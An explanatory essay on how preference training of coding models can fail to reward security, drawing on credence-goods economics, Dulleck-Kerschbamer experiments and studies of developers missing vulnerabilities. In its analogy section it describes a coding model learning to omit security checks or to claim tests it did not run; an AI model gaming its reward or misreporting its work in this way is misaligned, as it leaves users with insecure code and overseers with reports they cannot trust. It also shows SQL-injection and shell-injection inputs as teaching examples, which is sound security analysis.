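# Preference training of coding models when raters cannot observe the quality that matters

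## Preference training and the kinds of quality a buyer can judge

Preference training is a family of methods for teaching an AI model to produce the outputs that people, or a second model standing in for them, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use preference training on chatbots and on coding models, which are language models that write and edit software. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define. For example, most programmers can pick which of two programs they like better, even though nobody has a formula for a well-organised program.

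Preference training can only teach a model distinctions that its raters can make. Most people who read or use a program miss much of what matters about it, especially whether an attacker can break in. Economists call such qualities credence qualities, and since 1973 they have studied how sellers behave when buyers cannot judge them.

### How preference training works

Preference training starts from a model that can already produce plausible answers because it has learnt from a large body of text and code. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the training into three steps.

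The developer first collects feedback. The model produces two answers to a request, such as "write a login function", and a rater picks one. "Rater" means anyone whose judgement becomes a training signal, whether a contractor paid per comparison or a programmer who accepts or rejects a suggestion at work. Pairwise choice was the original form of feedback, introduced independently by two research groups in 2011, before the name RLHF existed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also counts corrections, written comments and implicit behaviour as feedback.

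Raters cannot compare every answer the model might ever give, so the developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes a request and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

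The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 1 and answer B scores 3. The gap is 2 and σ(2) is about 0.88, so B is predicted to win 88 comparisons in 100. Scores of 101 and 103 would give the same prediction, since only the gap matters, and a gap of zero means either answer is equally likely to win. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices by adjusting the reward model to minimise the sum of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. With a gap of 2 in B's favour, a rater who picks B adds 0.13 to that sum and a rater who picks A adds 2.13, so the least expected choices change the scores most. The gap therefore measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, but not why. A gap of 2 may come from a serious bug in A or from tidier comments in B.

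In the last step, the coding model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People never see most of these answers. A penalty usually keeps the coding model from drifting too far from where it started. Some methods skip the reward model and train the coding model directly on the raters' choices, but they still rely on the same judgments.

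Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that one can learn an actor's goals from their behaviour. This inference works only for qualities the actor can observe, so a shopper's choice between two jars that look identical gives no information about which one is contaminated.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, such as the cut of a coat, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only in use, such as the taste of a wine. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense.

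A car repair has search, experience and credence qualities. When a driver takes a car to a garage because of a grinding noise, the quoted price and the distance from home are search qualities. Whether the noise stops is an experience quality, and whether the car needed the repair it got is a credence quality. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car that needs only an adjustment to the motor. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine instead, the car runs just as it would have after the adjustment, so the driver does not notice the difference. The driver also may not know whether the mechanic fitted the part on the bill.

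Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, list software among their prime examples of credence goods, along with medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city. They point out that economists use the term in two senses, and the difference matters for code. In their own work, as in the 2006 survey, the buyer does not know which treatment is needed but notices afterwards whether the problem has gone away. Other economists use the term for goods such as organic food or dolphin-safe tuna, where buyers know what they want but never find out whether they got it.

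Someone who orders a login page wants one that attackers cannot get past, but may not notice a security hole until somebody exploits it, because the page works normally until then. The driver of a badly repaired car, by contrast, soon notices that the problem remains. Formal models of markets with experts mostly assume that buyers can tell afterward whether their problem was fixed, so their results apply only approximately to insecure code.

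### Two login functions

Here are two versions of a function that checks a name and password against a database. Both are written in Python and use SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The function returns the user's number if a row matches and returns nothing otherwise.

```python
# Version A
def log_in(db, name, password):
    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
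             "' AND password_hash = '" + hash_password(password) + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()

# Version B
def log_in(db, name, password):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password_hash = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name, hash_password(password))).fetchone()
```

Version A builds the query by inserting the user's raw text into it. Version B puts question marks in the query and passes the name and the hashed password separately, as parameters. Both versions let Alice in when she types her name and the right password, and both reject her when the password is wrong.

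Now let an attacker type `alice' --` into the name field, with any password at all. Version A produces this query:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password_hash = '...'
```

The attacker's quotation mark closes the name early. In SQL, two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, so the database ignores the password check and the attacker is logged in as Alice. Security engineers call this SQL injection. In version B the same text reaches the database as a value and never as part of the command, so the database looks for a user whose name is literally `alice' --` and finds none.

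An ordinary user can find the flaw by luck. A user named O'Brien who tries version A will get a database error, because the apostrophe breaks the query in the same way. A rater who tests with "alice" and "bob" will see nothing wrong.

The properties of such a function sort into Nelson's and Darby and Karni's categories, but they sort differently for different people.

| Property of the login function | For an ordinary user | For a security specialist reading the code |
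|---|---|---|
| Length, naming, comments | Search | Search |
| The right password works and a wrong one fails | Experience | Search, mostly |
| Ease of changing the code a year later | Experience, after months | Search, roughly |
| Resistance to injected queries | Credence | Search |
| Strength of the stored password hashes | Credence | Search, given the rest of the program |
| Whether the coding model ran the tests it reported | Credence | Credence without the logs |

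The row on password hashes applies to both versions. A production system would add a different random string to each user's password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. `hash_password` receives only the password, so it cannot do this. A reader who had already noticed this was judging a quality that most users of the page cannot judge.

### The flaw in plain view

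The whole defect in version A is in two lines of source code that any rater can open. One might object that open code cannot have credence qualities, because economists' standard examples usually involve something the buyer never sees, such as the inside of an engine.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. A mechanic who has to hand over the old part can't charge for a replacement that never happened. But the part helps show whether the replacement was necessary only if the customer can tell a worn bearing from a sound one. Similarly, anyone can use source code to confirm what the seller delivered, but only people who can read it can judge whether it was good enough.

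The category a quality falls into therefore depends on who is judging it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer accept this for markets, where a customer who can make the diagnosis may face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The study does not isolate knowledge as the cause, since doctors' families may differ from other patients in other ways, but this pattern would be expected if surgeons recommend fewer doubtful operations to people who can question them.

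Raters differ from one another in the same way, and they also have limited time. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object while watching it on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object because this looked like grasping to them. Unlike those raters, raters of code have the information they need, but Casper and colleagues argue that limited time, attention or care can have the same effect as missing information, and that raters paid per example have a reason to hurry.

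Extra time does not always help raters find errors. In one experiment, people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with no time limit. In work by Perry and colleagues, people missed security vulnerabilities that code assistants had introduced.

For training, the useful distinction is between visible quality, which a rater can judge in the time given, and hidden quality, which matters but which the rater cannot judge in that time. This differs slightly from the economists' distinction. Ease of changing the code is an experience quality, because the program's owner will find out about it within a year, but a rater with ten minutes cannot judge it. Most raters cannot judge security either, and most owners still cannot after using the program.

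### Where training signals come from in 2026

Paid human comparisons are only one source of feedback for coding models, and probably no longer the main one. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who build coding models at the software company Cursor, write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers train such models primarily in simulated coding environments. In these environments, the model works on a realistic task and a program checks the result, usually by running automated tests. Often no person writes the tests either. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the developers had other models draft candidate tests and kept those on which the drafts agreed most (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). In *CodeMidas* (2026), the reward comes from running synthesised tests, without a reward model.

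AI judges assess qualities that tests cannot. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes scoring web pages with a model that works through a checklist of about 26 items per task. The items are grouped under function, content, visual quality, layout, user experience and technical matters, with no separate security category. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) lists rewards for correctness, succinctness and sound engineering principles, with further rewards for coding style and communication.

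User behaviour is a third source. Cursor turns users' responses to its deployed model into rewards. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 working sessions between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, then had a model label each user reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Compared with ordinary training on the same kind of data, training on these labels raised the success rate on an internal benchmark of software tasks from 14.8% to 28.1%.

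The evidence on paid comparisons is older. In 2023, Casper and colleagues called RLHF the primary strategy for finetuning language models and gave GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a 2026 coding model's training still relies on paid raters.

Replacing the paid rater does not by itself solve the problem of the login function. Both versions pass a test that tries one right password and one wrong one, and only someone already thinking of injection will write a test that distinguishes them. The Qwen Team concedes that tests cover only a small part of what users intend. It regards users themselves as the most faithful judges, because the intent is theirs, and as fairly hard to game, because they respond to how useful the result is. These are good arguments about experience qualities, but they fail for credence qualities, since an engineer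 who tries version A, finds that it works and moves on to the next request has signalled either approval or nothing. Among the negative replies in the Qwen data, 56.6% concerned errors in execution and 21.1% misunderstood requests, both of which users notice. Expert reviewers could notice the defects that users miss, and the Qwen Team rates their judgement as both faithful and hard to game, but there are too few of them to supply a training signal at scale.

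The feedback that trains coding models may favour qualities people can see over ones they cannot. Secure code often has visible drawbacks, such as an extra check, a longer function or a refusal to accept convenient input. A rater who sees these drawbacks and misses the benefit has a reason to choose the other answer. If raters and tests cannot tell two versions apart, their feedback favours neither, and the model keeps producing whichever was more common in the code it first learnt from.

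## The economic model of expert services and its laboratory test

Dulleck and Kerschbamer built a small mathematical model of a market for credence goods, and Dulleck and colleagues later had 936 students play it for money. The theory predicted that either of two rules would protect buyers, but in the laboratory one worked and the other made almost no difference. This matters for coding models because letting raters read the source code resembles the rule that failed.

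### A market with two treatments

Each buyer in the model has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and the buyer does not know which. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 points and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 points to the buyer, and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Experts first post a price for each treatment. After seeing the prices, a buyer either stays out of the market and keeps 1.6 points or commits to an expert and accepts whatever treatment and bill follow. The expert can find out the size of the problem for free before choosing the treatment.

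Afterwards, the buyer knows only whether the problem has gone away. This leaves room for three kinds of fraud, which *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) illustrates with a car's broken cooler. Undertreatment is supplying less than the problem needs. If the car needs a new cooler and the mechanic replaces only the gasket, the cooler may work for a few days and then leak again. Overtreatment is supplying more than the problem needs, such as fitting a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough. Overcharging is billing for more than was supplied, such as fitting the gasket and charging for a new cooler.

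Undertreatment and overtreatment both waste resources. Overcharging only moves money from the buyer to the expert, although people who fear it may put off repairs or stop going to mechanics. In this model, the buyer discovers only undertreatment, because in the other two cases the car runs.

### What each rule should achieve

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) derives the predictions for a market in which four experts compete for four buyers, everyone meets only once, and an expert without customers earns nothing. One way to compare the rules is by the total income of all eight people. The right treatment costs 4 points on average and is worth 10, so each buyer who gets it adds 6 points to total income, which can reach at most 24.

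With no rule at all, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher of the two posted prices, p. Buyers foresee this. Half of them have the small problem and gain 10, the other half gain nothing, and all of them pay p, so a buyer can expect

0.5 × (10 − p) + 0.5 × (0 − p) = 5 − p

A buyer who stays out earns 1.6. Prices are whole numbers, so buyers accept a price of 3 and refuse a price of 4. Competition leaves the price at 3 because experts make no profit at 2. On average, each expert earns 1 and each buyer earns 2, for a total income of 12. The other 12 points are lost because, on average, two of the four buyers have the big problem and pay for a treatment that does not solve it.

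In this model, liability means the expert must solve the buyer's problem. Experts can still bill everyone for the expensive treatment, and buyers expect them to, so again only the higher price matters. Since the bill is the same either way, an expert has no reason to use the expensive treatment when the cheap one is enough. The average cost is then 4, and competition brings the price down to 5. Buyers expect to earn 10 − 5 = 5, experts earn 1, and total income is 24. Experts overcharge every buyer who has the small problem, but this does no harm because the price already allows for it.

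Verifiability means that the buyer can see which treatment the expert delivered, though not whether it was the right one. Experts can no longer overcharge by billing for a treatment they didn't deliver, but they can still undertreat or overtreat. The theory nevertheless predicts a total income of 24 because of the prices experts would choose to post.

### Why equal markups should make experts honest

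An expert's markup on a treatment is its price minus its cost. Suppose an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment, which gives a markup of 1, and could charge any of three prices for the expensive one.

| Price of the expensive treatment | Markup on it | What a selfish expert does | What the buyer can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Always gives the cheap treatment | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 7 | 1 | Earns 1 either way | 10 − 5 = 5, if the expert is honest |
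| 8 | 2 | Always gives the expensive treatment | 10 − 8 = 2 |

If the cheap treatment is priced at 3 and the expensive one at 6, the expert earns more from the cheap treatment and gives it to everyone, so buyers with the big problem pay 3 for a treatment that doesn't solve it. If the expensive treatment is priced at 8, the expert earns more from it and gives it to everyone, so all problems get solved but every buyer pays 8. At 7, the two markups are equal and the expert gains nothing by giving the wrong treatment. An honest expert will then charge 3 half the time and 7 half the time, an average of 5.

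A buyer who knows the experts' costs can work all this out from the posted prices. Buyers therefore choose the expert who posts 3 and 7, and experts with other prices lose their customers. Nobody has to check the treatment against the diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that something like this happens in garages that charge the same hourly rate for every job.

The argument depends on what experts do when they are indifferent. An expert who earns 1 point either way has no reason to cheat or to be honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that such an expert gives the right treatment and that everybody knows this. They acknowledge that without this assumption the theory allows other outcomes, in which buyers believe that experts with equal markups deliberately mistreat their customers. They consider these outcomes implausible because a slight feeling of guilt would be enough to make an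 indifferent expert honest. They also call it a very strong assumption that buyers know the experts' costs. Even a one-point change in the price of the expensive treatment, in either direction, reduces the buyer's expected payoff from 5 to 2.

### The experiment

Dulleck and colleagues divided their students into groups of eight, with four buyers and four experts who kept their roles for 16 rounds. Participants had to answer control questions correctly before starting, and earned €14 on average. The experiment had 16 versions, one for every combination of four features: liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. Without competition, the computer paired each buyer with one expert at random. With competition, buyers saw the prices of all four experts and chose among them. With reputation, buyers could recognise experts they had dealt with before, but they did not learn how those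 experts had treated anyone else.

In this experiment an expert who did not trade also received 1.6 points, which changes the predictions. With no rule and no competition, the highest price a buyer would accept was 3, which left the expert only 1 point, so the theory predicted no trade. Under either rule, an expert without competitors could keep most of the gains. The predicted prices were 6 and 10 with verifiability and 8 with liability, and in both cases the buyer could expect 2 points. With competition, the most likely prices were the ones Erlei derives.

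The table below gives results for the versions without reputation. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved, after subtracting what people would have earned by staying out. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with the big problem who got the cheap treatment.

| Rule | Trade, no competition | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Trade, competition | Efficiency | Undertreatment |
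|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 88% | 34% | 53% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 99% | 92% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 98% | 88% | Impossible |

Liability worked roughly as predicted, but buyers without a choice of expert paid more under it, an average of 7.77 points compared with 7.08 with no rule.

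With no rule, the market did better than the theory predicted because some of the students playing experts were honest. About 27% of experts gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and a similar share always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Buyers still earned only 1.00 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by not trading, and they were slow to learn that trading left them worse off. In the two versions without liability or competition, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a treatment that worked, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

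Verifiability should have produced full efficiency, but surprisingly it did no better than having no rule. Only about 4% of the prices experts posted had equal markups. Under verifiability alone, the prices they posted most often were 6 and 8. These look fair because they give an honest expert and the buyer 3 points each on average. But the markup is 4 on the cheaper treatment and 2 on the more expensive one, so an expert can earn more by undertreating.

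Equal markups did not make experts honest either. When experts posted them, 40% of the buyers with the small problem got the expensive treatment. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to the experts' sense of fairness. At prices of 4 and 8, an expert earns 2 points from either treatment. A buyer with a small problem ends up with 6 points if treated honestly and 2 if overtreated, so an expert who dislikes earning less than the buyer can equalise their earnings by overtreating, without losing any points. The theory had assumed that an indifferent expert would favour the buyer, but some of the students did the opposite.

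Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck develop this explanation in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods*. Kind experts can only improve on the prediction for markets with no rule, because it is the worst case. With verifiability and equal markups, the prediction is the best case, so spiteful or envious experts can only make the outcome worse. Liability performs as predicted whether experts are selfish, kind or envious. Dulleck and colleagues note the irony that the 2006 survey had recommended asking the mechanic for the old part, since that advice prevents false bills, which were not what made these markets inefficient.

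Competition lowered prices by about two points and increased trade under every rule, but it did not make experts more honest. With no rule, efficiency was 13% with competition and 18% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Under verifiability, competition raised efficiency from 16% to 34%, still far below the predicted 100%. Under liability, competition shifted so much of the gains to buyers that experts earned less than they would have by not trading.

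With no rule and no competition, reputation raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment hardly changed, going from 53% to 56%. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that letting experts build a reputation may even hurt buyers by making them too trusting. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found large benefits from reputation in markets where buyers always detected cheating. In a credence goods market, a buyer may never detect it, so a good record is weaker evidence of honesty. The experiment by Dulleck and colleagues may also have understated the effect of reputation, because buyers could draw only on their own experience.

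### Taxis and computer repairs

Students in a laboratory may cheat more or less readily than people whose living depends on their customers. Two field experiments tested whether professionals exploit their customers' ignorance.

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports on 348 taxi rides that five undercover passengers took in Athens, on 16 routes and in three roles. In the first role, the passenger named a destination in Greek. In the second, he added, also in Greek, that he did not know the city. In the third, he said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know the national fare rules either. Drivers took passengers in the second and third roles on detours about twice as long as those in the first. Most drivers charged honestly, but passengers in the English-speaking role paid more than the correct fare for the distance on about one in five rides, compared with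 around 5% in the other two roles.

The fares rewarded detours. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011) analyzed 174 of these rides earlier, in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, and calculated that a driver earned about €0.37 for each minute of detour after paying for fuel, and about €0.16 for a minute in a traffic jam. Passengers who knew the city presumably got shorter rides because they would have noticed a detour.

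Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter ran the other experiment in Austria. They brought computers with the same destroyed memory module to 61 repair shops. The repair takes no more than half an hour. All customers said they needed a receipt, but some said they would pay for the repair themselves and others said their insurance would cover it. The University of Cologne summarized the results in *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016). The average bill was €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it. Twenty-seven shops listed their working time on the invoice, which averaged 33 minutes for uninsured customers and 61 minutes for insured ones. This difference accounts for about 70% of the extra cost. Five shops also made unnecessary repairs for insured customers.

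Of the 61 shops, 58 fixed the computer. Professionals in both field experiments overtreated and overcharged, while the main problem in the laboratory was undertreatment. These results are largely compatible, because undertreatment would have been easy to detect in the field. Passengers notice if they do not arrive, and customers notice if a computer does not start. Dulleck and colleagues add that in medicine, where overtreatment is the bigger worry, patients often do not pay the bill themselves and doctors do not set their own fees. The kind of fraud to expect depends on what is profitable for the expert and what the customer can detect.

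### Coding models as experts

All these studies concern people who trade for money, so applying their results to preference training is an analogy. Erlei has also put language models in the expert's role, but those models were already trained, so the results concern how models behave in a market, not how raters shape them. The table shows one way to match the expert market to preference training.

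| Economic model | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Expert | The coding model |
| Buyer | The rater, who stands in for the eventual user |
| Big or small problem | A task that needs protection against attack, or one that does not |
| Diagnosis | Working out which protections the task needs |
| Expensive or cheap treatment | Code with the protections, or code without them |
| Price | None; the closest counterpart to the markup is the score from the reward model |
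| Undertreatment | A missing security check |
| Overtreatment | Needless defensive complexity |
| Overcharging | Claiming tests or checks that the model did not carry out |
| Verifiability | The rater can read the code, but may not know whether it is adequate |
| Liability | Insecure code never earns a good score on a task that needs protection |

A web page where strangers can upload files should check the size and type of every file. The same checks would be overtreatment in a script that renames holiday photos on its owner's laptop.

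Suppose that raters cannot tell which task needs the checks. Their choices can then depend on whether the checks are present, but not on whether the task needs them. If raters dislike the extra lines, code without checks gets the higher score, and training pushes the model to leave the checks out of both programs. If the developer tells raters to favour visible precautions, training pushes the model to add checks to both. These cases correspond to the experts who charged 6 and 8 for the expensive treatment.

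If the two kinds of code score the same, the markups are equal, but the analogy is weaker. The expert in the theory already knows the diagnosis and is assumed to act on it when there is no reason to cheat. A coding model that gets equal scores keeps the habits it learnt from earlier code. Equal scores do not spoil good habits, but they cannot teach the model to put the checks in the upload page and leave them out of the photo script. The model can learn this only if the score depends on what the task needs, which somebody has to diagnose.

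### Which results carry over

A coding model has no profit motive, but this weakens the analogy less than one might expect. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and this selection is enough to produce something like undertreatment without any intent to deceive. A bigger difference is that the expert in the theory always knows which treatment is right, whereas a coding model may omit a check because it has never learnt about the danger the check guards against.

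Some economists have dropped the assumption of perfect diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues study experts who can invest in a more accurate diagnosis. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that when buyers in these experiments had insurance, experts invested less in accuracy and gave the wrong treatment more often. Preference training may have a similar problem. If raters do not notice a wrong diagnosis, their feedback does not train the model to diagnose better. This is an inference, since the experts in the experiments were people spending money rather than models in training.

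Raters also do not bear the harm. Laboratory buyers who were undertreated lost points and found out at once, and many then stopped trading for a while. A paid rater who prefers a vulnerable login function loses nothing when someone breaks into it a year later. Users who accept or reject code at work have more at stake, but they have usually approved the code before they discover the flaw. Preference training therefore mostly lacks the limited discipline that buyers imposed on sellers by refusing to trade.

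The closest parallel from field experiments is a customer whose bill someone else pays. Besides the computer repairs, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a second taxi experiment in Athens, in which drivers overcharged 37% of passengers who said their employer would reimburse them and 20% of those who did not. In these studies the employer or insurer took over the cost, so the results show that sellers take advantage of customers who have little reason to watch the bill. The worry about code is that sellers will skimp on hidden work when someone else will suffer for it, which these studies do not show.

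The lack of prices affects the equal-markup result more than any other. That result depends on experts posting prices and buyers comparing them, but raters do not see the scores and cannot switch to a model with better incentives. The developer sets the incentives by choosing the raters, their instructions and any automated tests. This is more like medicine, where an insurer or a government often sets the fees.

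Experiments on doctors' pay may therefore be a better guide than the market model. In one that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, medical students tended to overtreat patients when paid for each service and undertreat them when paid a fixed fee per patient. Dulleck and colleagues found the same sensitivity to incentives in their market with verifiability. When the expensive treatment was priced at 8 points, overtreatment was 0% with the cheap treatment priced at 7 and 38% with it priced at 4. By analogy, rewarding a coding model for every visible precaution would encourage needless ones, and rewarding it only for finished tasks would encourage it to leave precautions out. This is probably the most useful result to apply here, because it requires only that behaviour follows relative rewards, which reinforcement learning is designed to achieve.

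In the economic model, the person who judges the treatment also pays for it. No one there corresponds to the developer, who employs the raters and then sells the trained coding model to somebody else. The theory fits the relationship between rater and coding model only by analogy. Its results apply more directly to the relationship between customer and developer, which is an ordinary market with prices and profits. The customer may well suffer the harm in that market, but the developer may know less than a mechanic does, because it may not know about a flaw that its raters missed.

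For that market, the results on competition and reputation are discouraging. Without liability, competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not make experts more honest. If customers of coding models compare speed, price and working output, developers have reason to compete on those, and nothing in the experiment suggests that security would improve as a result. But unlike the experts in the experiment, a developer can change what its own coding model gets rewarded for, and it has a commercial reason to do so if customers can find out which models write secure code.

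Verifiability looks even less promising for coding models than it was for the students. It failed in their market even though buyers learned after every round whether the treatment had worked and experts knew exactly what each buyer needed. A rater reading code often doesn't learn whether it works and can't assume that the model has identified exactly what is needed.

Liability carries over best to model training, since it worked regardless of the experts' motives. But it was easier to impose in the laboratory, where the software removed the option to undertreat and nobody had to detect or prove a failure. Dulleck and colleagues warn that strict liability is difficult in real markets, because a court may be unable to establish whether a treatment worked, and the outcome can also depend on what the customer did. A training rule that denied good scores to insecure code would face the same difficulty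 earlier, because someone would have to recognise the insecure code before the score was given.

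## What raters notice when they compare code

Several studies since 2022 have tested how often programmers recognise insecure code, either by asking them to compare two programs or by watching them work with a coding assistant. In the most direct test, developers who compared a secure program with a vulnerable one usually called them equally secure and rarely chose the vulnerable one. When a rater overlooks a flaw, training does not discourage it, but a preference for the flawed program trains the model to write more code like it.

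### A comparison with known answers

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodePrefBench, a collection of 1,364 pairs of short programs. In most pairs, one program is measurably better because it passes tests that the other fails, needs fewer processor instructions, or lacks a vulnerability that a static analyser finds in the other. A static analyser searches source code for known patterns of vulnerability without running it.

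The 207 security pairs came from 351 vulnerabilities that static analysers had found in Python code. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o repair the code, then reran the analysers to confirm that the warnings were gone. GPT-4o also wrote a new description of each task, because the original descriptions matched the vulnerable code. One of them asked for a hash made with SHA-1, an outdated algorithm, so the insecure program seemed to follow the instructions better than the repaired one.

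Eighteen software developers judged the pairs, with three judging each pair and the majority deciding. Two-thirds of the developers had degrees in computer science, and nearly all had programmed for more than two years. A tie counted as half a correct answer, the average score for guessing. Liu and colleagues report the scores and the share of ties, and the other columns in this table are calculated from those by subtraction.

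| Property | Pairs | Score | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right when not tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The developers rated 73.9% of the pairs as ties on security, which contributed about 37 points to the score of 59.7%. The other 22.7 points came from correct choices. There were about 153 ties, 47 correct choices and 7 wrong ones. When the developers saw a difference, they were right in 47 of 54 cases, or 87%. With so few cases, any true rate from about 76% to 94% would fit the data.

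The scores for efficiency and security fell short for different reasons. Developers usually had an opinion about which program was faster, but it was wrong in one pair out of five. They mostly had no opinion about which was more secure.

The raters were still confident in their security judgements, reporting high confidence in 80.8% of them and very high confidence in the other 19.2%. They spent about 9 minutes per pair when judging security or efficiency, compared with 6.8 for correctness. Their notes partly explain the lower scores, since they could check correctness by running the code, but judging the other two properties required specialist knowledge.

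The raters were confident, unlike the buyers in the economic model, who know that they cannot judge the treatment and refuse to pay much for it. Their confidence also makes their mistakes hard to filter out, because this study had no low-confidence votes for a company to discard.

In one of the security pairs, all three developers chose the vulnerable program. Both programs look up a running process by its number, using the `ps` command. The vulnerable one does this through `os.popen`, which passes the whole line to the system's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Someone who enters `$(rm -rf *)` instead of a number can make the shell delete files. The secure version uses `subprocess.run` to start `ps` directly, so the same text is treated only as an invalid process number. Version A of the login function has a similar flaw, because the user's text becomes part of a command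 there too.

### How far the result reaches

The 18 developers were generalists, and security specialists would presumably have judged fewer pairs "equally secure". That verdict is also ambiguous, because a developer might give it after finding both programs safe, finding both unsafe or being unable to tell. Majority voting also hid cases where one developer spotted a flaw and the other two did not, since those pairs still counted as ties.

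Some labels may be wrong, because static analysers sometimes warn about harmless code, and in those cases "equally secure" was the right answer. The analysers also find only known patterns in the text, so the collection would not include flaws that depend on how several parts of a large program fit together. Raters would probably find those flaws harder to spot. GPT-4o's repairs may also have differed from the original code in style, which could have swayed some votes.

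Several language models from 2024 scored above 97% on the same security pairs, although the best of them scored only 68.9% on correctness, well below the developers. These scores are too old to describe current models, but they show that a reader with the right knowledge could tell most of the secure programs from the vulnerable ones from the code alone. This is one reason to consider AI reviewers as an aid to raters.

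### Accepting an assistant's code

Programmers also judge code when they accept or reject an assistant's suggestions, and companies such as Cursor use those decisions to train models. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the internet. The table shows the share of each group that wrote a fully secure solution.

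| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to an SQL table | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On the SQL task, the assistant often built the query by joining pieces of text, as version A of the login function does. Of the people who had the assistant, 36% submitted code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it.

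One participant got code for signing messages that was insecure and also failed to run because it did not load a required library. The participant used the error messages to identify and fix the missing library, wrote tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. The participant was careful, but checked only for problems that running the program could reveal.

On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. People with insecure solutions also trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from people with secure solutions.

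People without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs on the SQL task, compared with 7% for people with security experience. The gap was similar on the encryption task, but there was little or none on the other three. If a company counted copying as approval, then on tasks like these two, people without security experience would approve outputs more often even though they are less able to judge them.

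The evidence that assistants cause insecure code is weaker than the table suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for people's backgrounds, the assistant's effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Other studies have had mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other experiments. In one, 58 students wrote a program in C, and access to Codex increased critical security bugs by at most 10%. In the other, 25 students and professionals used GitHub Copilot, which improved security on more complex problems and had no significant effect on simpler ones. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, also found both improvements and risks.

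Mousavi and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 44 professional developers. Each wrote two pieces of Java code, one with Copilot and one without, and knew that the researchers would assess security. On the harder task, connecting a program to a user's Gmail account, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91% and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. It made no significant difference to security, and none of the solutions the researchers assessed was fully secure.

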